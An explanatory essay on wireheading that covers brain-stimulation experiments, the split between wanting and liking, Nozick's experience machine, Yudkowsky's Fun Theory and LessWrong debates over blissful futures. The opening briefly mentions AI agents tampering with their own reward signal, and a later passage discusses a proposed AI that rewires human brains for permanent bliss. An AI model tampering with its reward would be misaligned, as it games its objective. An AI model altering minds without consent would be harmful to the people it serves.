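# Yudkowsky's Fun Theory and the LessWrong debate over wireheaded futures

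## What wireheading is and why philosophers argue about it

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain or mind, rather than through the activities that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a pedal to send current through a wire into their own brains. Futurists later used it for a possible future in which people with enough technical power adjust their minds to feel intense pleasure all the time and stop doing anything else. In a more extreme version, there are no people left, only orgasmium (also called hedonium), which is matter arranged solely to produce as much pleasure as possible. AI researchers also use "wireheading" for an agent that tampers with its own reward signal, which need not involve any pleasure.

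Whether such a future would be wonderful or catastrophic depends largely on whether anything besides pleasure matters for its own sake. Philosophers have disagreed about that since Plato and Epicurus. One modern debate about it took place mainly on two websites.

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about human reasoning, begun in 2006. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, a new community site where readers could also publish essays. His first essay against pleasure as the only goal, "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)", dates from November 2007. His series on Fun Theory, the study of what would make very long and powerful lives worth living, ran from December 2008 to January 2009, and "Value is Fragile" appeared at the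 end of that January. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote on LessWrong as "Yvain" before starting his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where he published "Wirehead Gods on Lotus Thrones". Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*, a later collection of his posts, dates the essay to 28 January 2014.

### The electrode experiments

James Olds and Peter Milner's discovery began with an accident at McGill University in Montreal, where Milner was still a graduate student. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he was testing a rat in an open enclosure, using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. The rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst.

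Olds and Milner then let rats control the current themselves, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The study used 15 male rats and between 0.5 and 5 volts, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains the procedure. Each rat spent three hours in a box with a large lever, and every press sent current to its brain. For the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and measured the share in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed the electrode's location as rewarding if the rat pressed more while the lever was live, and punishing if it pressed less. Stimulation at many locations made no difference. In the septal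 area, just above the hypothalamus, they judged the stimulation's control over the animal's behavior "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave fuller numbers. A rat whose pedal delivered nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by leaning on it to look out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. A rat with a rewarding electrode pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often produced 5,000 presses an hour, and one site in the midbrain produced 7,000.

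Olds took seriously the possibility that the cramped box had simply produced a compulsive movement and that the rats were not seeking the current. So he had hungry rats run a maze with brain stimulation at the end. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, although they had received no current yet that day to "whet" their desire. He also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next stimulation. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to the feet for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

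In the popular version of this story, which Alexander repeats, the rats pressed the lever instead of eating or sleeping until they died. Olds's own results varied with the placement of the electrode. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, the site that had made the 1954 paper famous, seemed to become sated. An animal that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for a whole day. The general picture does hold for some sites. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes rats that press for a day or more until they drop from exhaustion, and *Dopamine and Beyond*, another review from that year, describes rats that choose stimulation over food and water.

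There are human cases too. Alexander's essay quotes a clinical description that he attributes to "chronic pain patients", though it concerns one woman. He probably found it in a Mind Hacks blog post, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), which has the same extract. It comes from *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986), published in the journal *Pain*. The patient was 48 and had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years she also had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively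 and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive.

### Wanting and liking

Wanting a thing and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems, so the rats and the woman may not have enjoyed the stimulation as much as their behavior suggests. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) recounts that Olds took the lever pressing as a sign of great enjoyment. The research separating wanting from enjoying came later.

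*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that in the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge tested this by observing facial reactions, which show enjoyment without requiring the animal to do any work. Rats, apes and human infants all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine caused pleasure, a rat without it should stop licking its lips at sugar. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant areas of some rats' brains. Those rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal signs of enjoyment when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without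 making them enjoy it more.

Human evidence supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as other people do. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge find especially telling, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and told the researchers that both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) reports an extreme case in which researchers stimulated particular neurons in rats' brains and so attracted the animals to something that caused them pain.

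This matters for the electrode experiments because pressing a lever is evidence of wanting. Olds's maze and electrified grid showed that the wanting was strong and goal-directed, but neither measured enjoyment. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) adds an anatomical reason to doubt that the stimulation was pleasant. Wanting involves a large, widely distributed system, while pleasure comes from a smaller set of "hotspots". An electrode placed somewhere in the brain's reward areas is therefore much more likely to stimulate wanting than liking.

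*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats wanting and liking as normally going together, and attributes most of the known exceptions to artificial interference with dopamine or to conditions such as addiction. That seems right for ordinary life, but it gives little support to the view that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, since a wire in the brain is also a highly artificial form of interference. A deeper uncertainty is what any animal feels. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to show that he means processes he can measure from outside, which may or may not come with conscious feelings.

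People can report what they feel, but their reports conflict. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a button to a 24-year-old man whom he was trying to "cure" of depression and homosexuality. The man pressed it some 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath recorded that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. But *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's study of two other patients, found that people will also stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The woman with the thalamic electrode fits neither description neatly, because she had erotic sensations but also begged for help in stopping. Alexander, who had written about wanting and liking in an earlier LessWrong post, "Are Wireheads Happy?", doesn't settle her case in the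 2014 essay, but guesses that she felt a mixture of bliss and compulsion.

So some of people's horror at wireheading may be horror at addiction, which a hedonist can share. Testing whether pleasure is enough requires a case in which the good experience is guaranteed. No experiment has produced such a case, so philosophers have had to stipulate one.

### The experience machine

The best-known attempt is by Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether you would plug in for life to a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head while neuropsychologists stimulated your brain to make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would believe that everything was really happening. You could choose two years of experiences from a large library,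 then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Other people could plug in as well, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them.

Nozick thought we would not, and offered three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob" who is not brave, kind or witty. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

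Nozick's machine differs from wireheading because its customers could choose a convincing appearance of struggle, friendship and discovery, while a wirehead gives up even the appearance. Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) adapts the example to wireheading. In his version, scientists offer "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for an abnormally long life, then launch you and the machine into deep space, where nobody can interfere. Most people he asked said no.

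Some of Muehlhauser's readers doubted that refusing the machine proves much. One suspected that the word "machine" put people off by calling up something like a morphine pump, and said that a rich enough simulation would be a different matter. Another pointed to the pull of the online game World of Warcraft and argued that what people say they would do is nearly worthless as evidence, predicting that the streets would be deserted if the machine existed. But that prediction doesn't settle the question either, because the woman with the electrode also kept going back to her machine, and few would take this as proof that it was good for her.

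### Hedonism and two kinds of value

These examples are objections to hedonism, a name used for two different claims. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people only ever act to gain pleasure or avoid pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asserted both within two sentences. Here "hedonism" on its own means the ethical claim.

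Psychological hedonism is harder to defend. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades does not seem to be after pleasure. A defender can reply that the soldier was seeking a last half-second of heroic satisfaction, but the fact that we can invent this explanation is no reason to believe it. The research on wanting and liking also counts against the view. Muehlhauser argues that if dopamine can make us pursue things without our enjoying them more, then pleasure is not the only thing we desire.

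Ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us, could be true even if we ultimately want other things too. Some people have argued that only pleasure is good for us because it is all we ultimately want. If that premise is false, the argument fails, but a hedonist can still say that evolution gave us plenty of desires for things that have no worth in themselves. One of Muehlhauser's readers raised a similar objection, asking who had ever defended hedonistic utilitarianism on the ground that pleasure is all anyone desires.

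The idea of orgasmium also assumes that pleasure can be separated from the rest of a life and manufactured in bulk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) calls a view of this kind the "simple picture", on which pleasure is a uniform feeling that is obviously good while it lasts, and reports that many took the electrode experiments as support for it. Others, such as the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, reject it. Ryle held that to enjoy an activity is to do it with absorbed attention, and that no separate feeling accompanies it. If he was right, there may be no such feeling to manufacture.

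The debate also relies throughout on the distinction between terminal values, which are things wanted for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things wanted because they help to get something else. If a woman takes a bus across town to spend the evening with an old friend, the ride has only instrumental value for her, and she would happily give it up if the friend moved in next door. She would say that she wanted the evening itself. A psychological hedonist replies that she is mistaken and wanted only the pleasure of it. An ethical hedonist can accept her account of what she wants, but holds that the pleasure is the only part worth having for its own sake. On that view, if a wire could give her more pleasure than the evening would, without making anyone else worse off, she would lose nothing that matters by staying at home.

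## Yudkowsky's case that pleasure alone is not enough

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* begins with a conversation he had some years earlier with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't choose to take them. Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's view.

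They did not disagree about how the pill would feel, which makes the case clearer than the electrode experiments, where nobody knows how much the rats enjoyed the current. The pill also involves a smaller sacrifice than Nozick's experience machine, since it replaces one kind of satisfaction rather than a whole life.

Yudkowsky opposes moralists who reduce every human desire to a desire for happiness, whether one's own or other people's. He grants that we tend to do things that make us happy, but denies that happiness is our only reason for doing them. If it were, he argues, it would be hard to explain how anyone cares about other people as more than a source of warm feelings.

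In his next example, Yudkowsky gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes an ibuprofen. He values the pain relief for its own sake, but he may also take the ibuprofen so that he can finish the post, and that may matter more to him. So to reduce all value to happiness, one has to show that nothing else counts at all, not just that happiness plays a part in most decisions or even that it is the most important result of every decision. Yudkowsky, who found the point in a paper by Sober and Wilson, calls this "a tough standard to meet".

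Everything Yudkowsky values involves people and their experiences at some point, and he does not claim that beauty or knowledge would matter in an empty universe. He imagines a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them, and decides that it has no value.

But Yudkowsky also cares whether the experiences are of something real. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the simulated environments of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they didn't know they were in one. He would refuse to enter a holodeck himself even if he could take a pill to forget doing so. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts or because someone was secretly arranging their lives.

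Yudkowsky concludes that "full value" requires both an objective part, a real discovery, and a subjective part, a person's joy in it. He does not say how much the joy is worth without the discovery. If a real discovery, properly enjoyed, is worth 100, the essay is compatible with the pill being worth as little as 1 or as much as 90. At 90, a future with twice as many people taking pills would be better than a future of real science. The ibuprofen example suggests that the figure is above zero, because Yudkowsky values relief from pain for its own sake and the relief involves no achievement. He calls becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" a waste of humanity's potential, but such a future could still have considerable value.

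### What the argument refutes

The argument is strong against psychological hedonism, the claim that people only ever pursue pleasure. Yudkowsky refuses the pill even though he accepts that it would be more fun. A psychological hedonist could reply that Yudkowsky refuses it to avoid the discomfort he feels at the thought of taking it. But the obvious explanation for that discomfort is that he cares about real discovery.

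Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against ethical hedonism. He asks whether we *should* care about the things that make us happy, apart from the happiness, but he mostly answers by reporting what he does care about. An ethical hedonist can accept that report and still say that Yudkowsky's life would go better if he took the pill. She can also cite the screensaver example in her favor, since Yudkowsky concedes that beauty is worth nothing until somebody experiences it. But that concession shows only that experience is necessary, not that its pleasantness is all that counts.

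The ethical hedonist's main evidence that pleasure is good is that it seems good to us. But it also seems to many people that making a discovery is better than merely feeling as if they had made one. The hedonist needs a reason to trust our judgment about pleasure and dismiss our judgment about discovery. The fact that our curiosity evolved isn't such a reason, because our fondness for pleasure evolved too.

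Luke Muehlhauser tries to strengthen the case with neuroscience in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. Besides research on dopamine, he cites a salt experiment. Rats normally gape in disgust at very salty water, but they enjoy it when their bodies are short of salt. Researchers recorded the brain activity that goes with wanting as they gave this water to rats that were short of salt for the first time. The rats wanted the salt immediately, although they had never enjoyed it. Muehlhauser also suggests that people confuse wanting with liking because a single neuron can carry both signals at different moments.

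Like the dopamine research, this counts only against psychological hedonism, because recordings from neurons can't show whether the things we pursue are worth having. Muehlhauser also concludes that programming an AI to maximize pleasure would not make it a good one. That conclusion also requires the premise that a good AI would give people what they desire, which an ethical hedonist would reject.

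Even as psychology, the evidence doesn't fully support the case. Muehlhauser says that people want to visit Costa Rica and help their loved ones succeed. One of his readers replied that perhaps people just want a hit of dopamine as well as the pleasure, in which case a better machine would stimulate both wanting and liking. The experiments can't rule that out. Yudkowsky's holodeck example is better evidence, because in it he objects to a fact about the world outside his head.

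### Fun Theory

Someone who refuses the pill still has to say what she wants instead, which is harder if she expects to live for thousands of years. LessWrong's topic page *Fun Theory* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that critics such as George Orwell had noticed authors seemed unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. He adds that opponents of life extension treated endless boredom as a decisive argument against it. If these critics and opponents are right, wireheading becomes much more attractive, because once people have done everything interesting, there may be nothing left to do but adjust their brains.

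In *Fun Theory*, an early web page, Yudkowsky (2002) set the modest goal of finding one kind of fun that would never run out and did not amount to "blissing out". His candidate was emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new problems, with satisfactions along the way and not just a burst of pleasure at the end. He contrasted this with eating in a virtual world, where you could have a million bags of potato chips without gaining weight, or try every good meal until there were none left. He called switching on the pleasure center directly the "least enlightened course of all". But he admitted that a drive to solve puzzles and a taste for fat are both arbitrary when viewed from far enough away.

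The later series went much further, with 26 essays listed under Fun Theory in *Original Sequences*. Yudkowsky condensed their advice in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which he addressed to novelists and futurists.

*High Challenge* (2008) starts from the old prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so people would need programs to help them through the hard parts, and eventually a player would just stare forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky would rather replace low-quality work with high-quality work. He thinks the value of a life depends on its whole course, not just its end state. One reader objected that the end state includes memories, so judging it leaves nothing out. One possible answer is that a more advanced version of Stock's pill could supply memories of a discovery the person never made.

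Yudkowsky also wants people to live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while futuristic utopias tend to give people more and more buttons whose effects are harder and harder to understand. He would ask what people could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build. He also wants their actions to have lasting consequences. A person who plays one superb video game after another has had many good experiences, but those experiences don't form a life story.

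Yudkowsky argues that other people matter partly because they are so complicated. Human brains are among the most complex things we deal with, and sympathy lets us deal with them in a way we can't deal with machines. He therefore warns against giving everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner, because this would simplify life by removing much of what is in it.

A hedonist could follow most of this advice and give people challenges and friends, because people who are bored, lonely or useless are usually unhappy. Many of the laws are predictions about how beings with our present emotions would feel. The first is a warning that streets paved with gold may sound wonderful to a tired peasant but be less fun after two months. Wireheading would change those emotions, so a successful wirehead would never tire of the gold. Yudkowsky acknowledges that such changes are possible when he says that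 people overshadowed by vastly superior beings would be unhappy unless someone altered them not to mind. He urges great caution about tampering with minds, but a change could be dangerous to attempt and still be good if it succeeded.

Fun Theory is therefore an argument against wireheading only if challenge, novelty and other people matter even to someone who would feel just as good without them. Yudkowsky thinks they do. In the comments on *Complex Novelty*, a reader asked how fun would differ from wireheading once nothing was left to improve in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that the trouble with wireheading is that it lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and relations between people, not that it is "internal". On this view, a closed virtual world could be a good place to live if its problems were hard and its other inhabitants had minds of their own.

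### Whether a growing mind runs out of fun

*Complex Novelty* (2008) is Yudkowsky's reply to a passage in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that he found "utterly horrifying". Peer, a character who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs. Before that he contributed new results to group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. A program he calls his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals, and each one completely absorbs him. Yudkowsky says that the last table leg taught Peer nothing new, and that he might as well have changed himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms.

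The worry is that a long enough life would leave everyone in Peer's position, because learning is fun but also uses up fun. A person solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time can discover some deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is less exciting, and a larger one probably offers few new ideas as deep. Cleverer people generalize faster, so they might seem to have less fun available to them. If so, Peer would do best to make himself stupid enough to find each table leg a new challenge.

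Yudkowsky answers that fun lies between the trivial and the impossible. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy, but others that were once out of reach become possible but very difficult. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore us, but it can't understand the Rubik's Cube, and humans seem to have many more ways of having fun than chimpanzees do.

He supports this with a rough comparison. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size, as 2^N. Far fewer of them must be fun, because many problems teach the same lesson. But he argues that even if the number of fun problems grew only as N², there would still be more than anyone could bear to work through before moving up to a higher level of intelligence. He doesn't say exactly what N measures. If it were the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion, N² would be roughly 7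 followed by 21 zeros. He uses the N² growth rate as an illustration and does not derive it.

Deep insights might still run out, leaving only shallow ones, such as the product of 845 and 109. Yudkowsky addresses this possibility with a sequence of numbers called the Busy Beaver sequence. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Its number of "states" measures the size of that table. Some of these machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the longest time that any machine with N states can run from a blank tape before stopping.

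The Busy Beaver numbers for machines with one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, Yudkowsky gave 47,176,870, a conjecture in 2008 that an online collaboration has since proved. For six, the best lower bound at the time already had 2,880 digits. No single program can calculate the whole sequence. If one could, you could find out whether any machine ever stops by running it for the Busy Beaver number of steps for its size, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every machine.

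Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that new record-holders keep doing something new, which no summary of the earlier ones could have predicted. With infinite time, a mind would come across the record-holder of every size, though it could never be certain that it had. The result would be something like an endless series of insights, none of them reducible to the ones before. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and that seems right. The mathematics shows that no finite theory covers every case, but not that each new case would be interesting, since a machine might be unpredictable because it is a mess.

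Some readers thought Yudkowsky was answering the wrong question. One asked what the point was of solving the Busy Beaver problem for 254 states, and found an eternity of proving theorems more horrifying than orgasmium. Another wrote that a clever enough mind would eventually see all problems as members of one class, "problems", and find the next one as dull as another piece of carpentry.

### Which repetitions are boring

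Yudkowsky takes up a version of that last worry in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), where he lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as something new. Then it becomes able to watch its own code run, and sees itself sort the possible moves and pick the top one, again and again. He admits a small fear that if he ever fully understood intelligence, all of life would look like that to him.

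Yudkowsky's solution is to count only some repetition as boring. Breathing and cell division are exempt because we can't avoid repeating them and they make more interesting activities possible. Thinking, changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, and caring about conscious minds are also exempt, because they stay the same only at a high level and leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and actions. Novelty matters for activities between the low-level processes and these high-level ones. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever is boring, even if the pixels change color each time. To be new, an activity has to offer something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover.

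Orgasmium fails this test because its experience never changes and it never learns anything. The exemption for breathing doesn't apply, because orgasmium's pleasure supports no other activity. The exemption for thinking doesn't apply either, because it depends on the variety that thinking allows, which orgasmium lacks.

Yudkowsky is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and he doubts that our present emotions follow his rule exactly. In his sense, a life can be boring even if the person living it never tires of it, so orgasmium's existence can be boring even though it wouldn't feel bored. He says evolution may have given us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now value novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. He treats this as a fact about humans and does not expect every intelligent mind to value novelty this way.

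Richard Hollerith, a reader of *Complex Novelty*, had already asked why anyone would need fun if they could modify themselves never to get bored. Another reader replied that people who shoot themselves in the head don't care about anything afterwards either, but that this is no reason to do it. The reply shows that people may have lost something even if they no longer want it. But the comparison is unfair to the wirehead, because a wirehead feels enormous pleasure and a dead person feels none.

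Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, asking whether Yudkowsky was describing the human idea of boredom or just his own. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, sex and status. They may want a new car every year, but for status, not because they expect to learn anything from it.

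One reader replied that these people's lives probably change enough to teach them something, and that they would find real video-game repetition unbearable. Another asked Hanson whether these people ate the same food every day and saw the same film on every trip to the cinema, since any life looks repetitive from far enough away. A third suggested that people learn without calling it learning, and that much of the fun of a video game comes from the brain's reward for learning.

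These replies show that people want variety, but Yudkowsky's argument requires that they want insight, and eating a different dinner every night is closer to changing the color of the pixels than to learning something. The same difficulty came up when a reader mentioned people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Someone suggested that they notice new details each time, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. Another reader answered that if "novelty" includes watching the same film over and over, a different word may be needed. Many people don't seem to share Yudkowsky's standard if it is strict, and loosening it to include them would make it a much weaker guide to how we should live.

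Hanson's objection casts doubt on whether learning is as central to human value as Yudkowsky claimed, but it does little to support orgasmium. The people Hanson describes want money, sex and promotions, and some of them might refuse Stock's pill as firmly as Yudkowsky did. Another commenter went further and saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

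## The case for bliss and Scott Alexander's lotus thrones

Another reader agreed with that commenter when LessWrong later reposted *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* for discussion, writing that happiness was all that mattered, no matter whose it was. A different reader tested this view by asking whether developing dementia in five years would be a good thing if it made you slightly happier and made no one else less happy.

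The first reader said yes. The reader disliked the thought of dementia and might even choose unhappiness instead, but considered that only a fact about their own desires and thought dementia would be morally better. They applied the same reasoning to freedom, preferring to let other people choose and asking how extra freedom could be a favor to someone who would dislike it.

This position is consistent, but it implies that losing your memory and most of your understanding is no loss at all, provided everyone feels fine. A hedonist can reply that our horror comes from real dementia, which frightens patients and exhausts their families, and that we can't stop feeling it when someone stipulates a painless case. That may explain part of the reaction, but a person can fully accept that nobody will suffer and still think that something would be lost.

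The reader's definition of happiness is harder to defend. It equates happiness with wanting to keep doing what you are doing, so a stronger desire means greater happiness. By that measure, Olds's rats were extremely happy, whatever they felt. Given the research on wanting and liking, a hedonist would do better to define happiness by how good an experience feels.

### "Welcome to Heaven" and Sotala's reply

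In January 2010 the LessWrong writer denisbider published "Welcome to Heaven", which complained that opponents of wireheading rarely said more than that it clearly wasn't what we want. He imagined a friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI that acts in our interests, with the power to rewire brains. He argued that what we get from exploring and creating is an enjoyable mental process, which the AI could produce directly, so nobody would need to explore or create anything. In his view, a utilitarian should therefore want the AI to use all available resources to make as many beings as possible and give them all permanent, supreme enjoyment, which could even be the kind an explorer or artist feels.

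Yudkowsky would reject the first step, since he denies that a discovery is valuable only for the joy it brings. But the argument about resources is a challenge for him too. Real exploration uses matter and energy that could support more happy beings, so anyone who values exploration has to say how much happiness they would give up for it.

Another common argument for wireheading is that a wirehead would be glad to be one, so those of us who refuse must be mistaken about what we want. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Kaj Sotala (2010) admitted he had used this argument himself but no longer thought it worked. Because pleasure and desire depend on separate systems, an engineer could wire you to crave the bliss, not care whether it continued, or enjoy it and still want it to stop. The wirehead's later approval therefore shows only how the engineer did the wiring.

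He then imagined an "anti-wirehead", a person rewired to feel excruciating pain and to seek more of it. If the pain ever stops, the anti-wirehead compulsively tries to get it back. Few people would say this compulsion makes the procedure acceptable, or that the victim was wrong not to want it beforehand.

The example counts against the argument from later approval, but it also helps the hedonist somewhat. If the anti-wirehead's pain is bad even though he wants it, then how an experience feels can matter regardless of what anyone desires. A hedonist can then ask why bliss shouldn't be good for people who don't want it. It may well be good for them, but that wouldn't make it the only good or give anyone the right to impose it.

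Sotala's title is too strong, as several readers noticed. One described a man who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, and then eats it all the time. In ordinary language, he was mistaken about not wanting sushi. Another reader pointed out that this man wrongly expected to dislike sushi, whereas someone who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. Yudkowsky is in the same position with Stock's pill.

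Wei Dai, a regular writer on the site, had made a more careful argument than the one Sotala attacked, and Sotala corrected his post to say so. Wei Dai suggested that a friendly AI might tell us we would prefer wireheading *if we knew what it felt like*. He distinguished changes of mind that come from new evidence, which we should welcome, from those that come from brain damage, which we shouldn't. For example, if you chose red ice cream over blue because you liked the color, and the AI predicted that you would choose blue if you knew how both tasted, surely you would switch.

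Sotala agreed that he would, because he already wanted the tastier ice cream. But if he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the AI's news would have changed nothing. He also doubted that anyone could learn what bliss is like and take that knowledge back into an ordinary state of mind, since a memory of happiness isn't happiness. Wei Dai answered that someone can know wireheading is "the best" feeling without knowing how good it is. Sotala conceded that this information might sway a few people.

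A critic of Sotala called the condition about blue ice cream neurotic and argued that wireheading has no sharp boundary. You would probably welcome a small improvement to your mood, then another, until you were one step short of being a complete wirehead and saw no reason to stop. This is a good objection to anyone who treats wireheading as sharply defined, but it doesn't show that becoming a complete wirehead is good. After the first few steps, the mind approving each change has already been altered, and the anti-wirehead shows that such approval can be worth very little.

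Wei Dai's modest conclusion seems right: people who have never felt such bliss shouldn't be completely sure that they would refuse it.

By 2011 the two sides were deadlocked over the burden of proof. In the discussion of *Why No Wireheading*, the writer muflax counted wireheading as a win, and one participant suggested that its opponents were confusing their feelings about the world with caring about the world itself. A critic replied that this treats maximizing the brain's reward as the natural default when people can't state their other goals coherently, although people have filled that gap with many different things.

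### Whether repeated pleasure counts less

Yudkowsky would reply to denisbider's arithmetic that more of the same bliss soon stops adding much. Wei Dai had already questioned this in "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" (2009). He asked how much you would pay to see a film once and to see it 100 times, then how much you would pay to save one stranger's life and to save 100. Most people wouldn't pay 100 times as much in either case. Yudkowsky treasured the first reaction, which he called boredom, but treated the second, known as scope insensitivity, as a failure to multiply.

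Wei Dai doubted that the reaction was a failure of arithmetic. He thought it was more likely an adaptation, as boredom is, because the brain multiplies well enough in other contexts and people undervalue even the second life saved. But he noted that some people say they value saving lives whatever they feel, whereas nobody values watching a film apart from the good feelings it produces. He therefore challenged Yudkowsky to find an argument for counting every life equally that does not also apply to every viewing of a film. "Saving lives feels good" fails this test because watching films feels good too. He later cited this post in *Wei Dai's Shortform* as an example of pointing out where Yudkowsky had not been careful enough.

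His readers proposed two ways to tell the cases apart. One was that 100 strangers are 100 different people, while the film is the same each time, so the proper comparison would be saving one accident-prone man 100 times. The other was that the value of anything might grow with the square root of its quantity. Watching the film 100 times would then be worth only 10 times as much as watching it once. But lives saved are added to the 8 billion people already alive, where the square-root curve is almost straight, so saving 100 people adds very nearly 100 times as much value as saving one. The same rule could produce both reactions, although it wouldn't show that lives keep their full value at every scale.

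Wei Dai's post remarks that we stop paying to see a film because the pleasure fades. A wirehead's pleasure never fades, so if fading pleasure is the whole reason for discounting repetition, the millionth hour of bliss is worth as much as the first. To reject that conclusion, Yudkowsky has to hold that novelty matters apart from how it feels, and he does. But Wei Dai describes a music lover who regrets no longer being moved by a favorite piece, and a wife who wishes she were as much in love as she once was. Both might gladly edit that kind of boredom away. Wei Dai expects that people would, on reflection, reduce some of their boredoms and keep others, since someone who removed the wrong ones could end up doing a single thing forever.

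### Bliss that responds to the world

Some defenders of bliss think people can have it and still lead active lives. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, uses "wirehead" for anyone whose altered reward system keeps them happy all the time, whether or not they lie still. The essay criticizes the use of wireheading to end conversations about hedonism, and tries to build a serious case for wireheading from what we know about how emotions change over time. Its aim, in the words of its subtitle, is to "Stay Positive Without Going Insane".

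The philosopher David Pearce has long argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, and he favors "gradients of bliss". *Wirehead Hedonism* contrasts this "paradise engineering" with wireheading by electrode. It predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will make it possible to end all suffering within a few centuries, and that our descendants could instead experience varying levels of well-being set by their genes.

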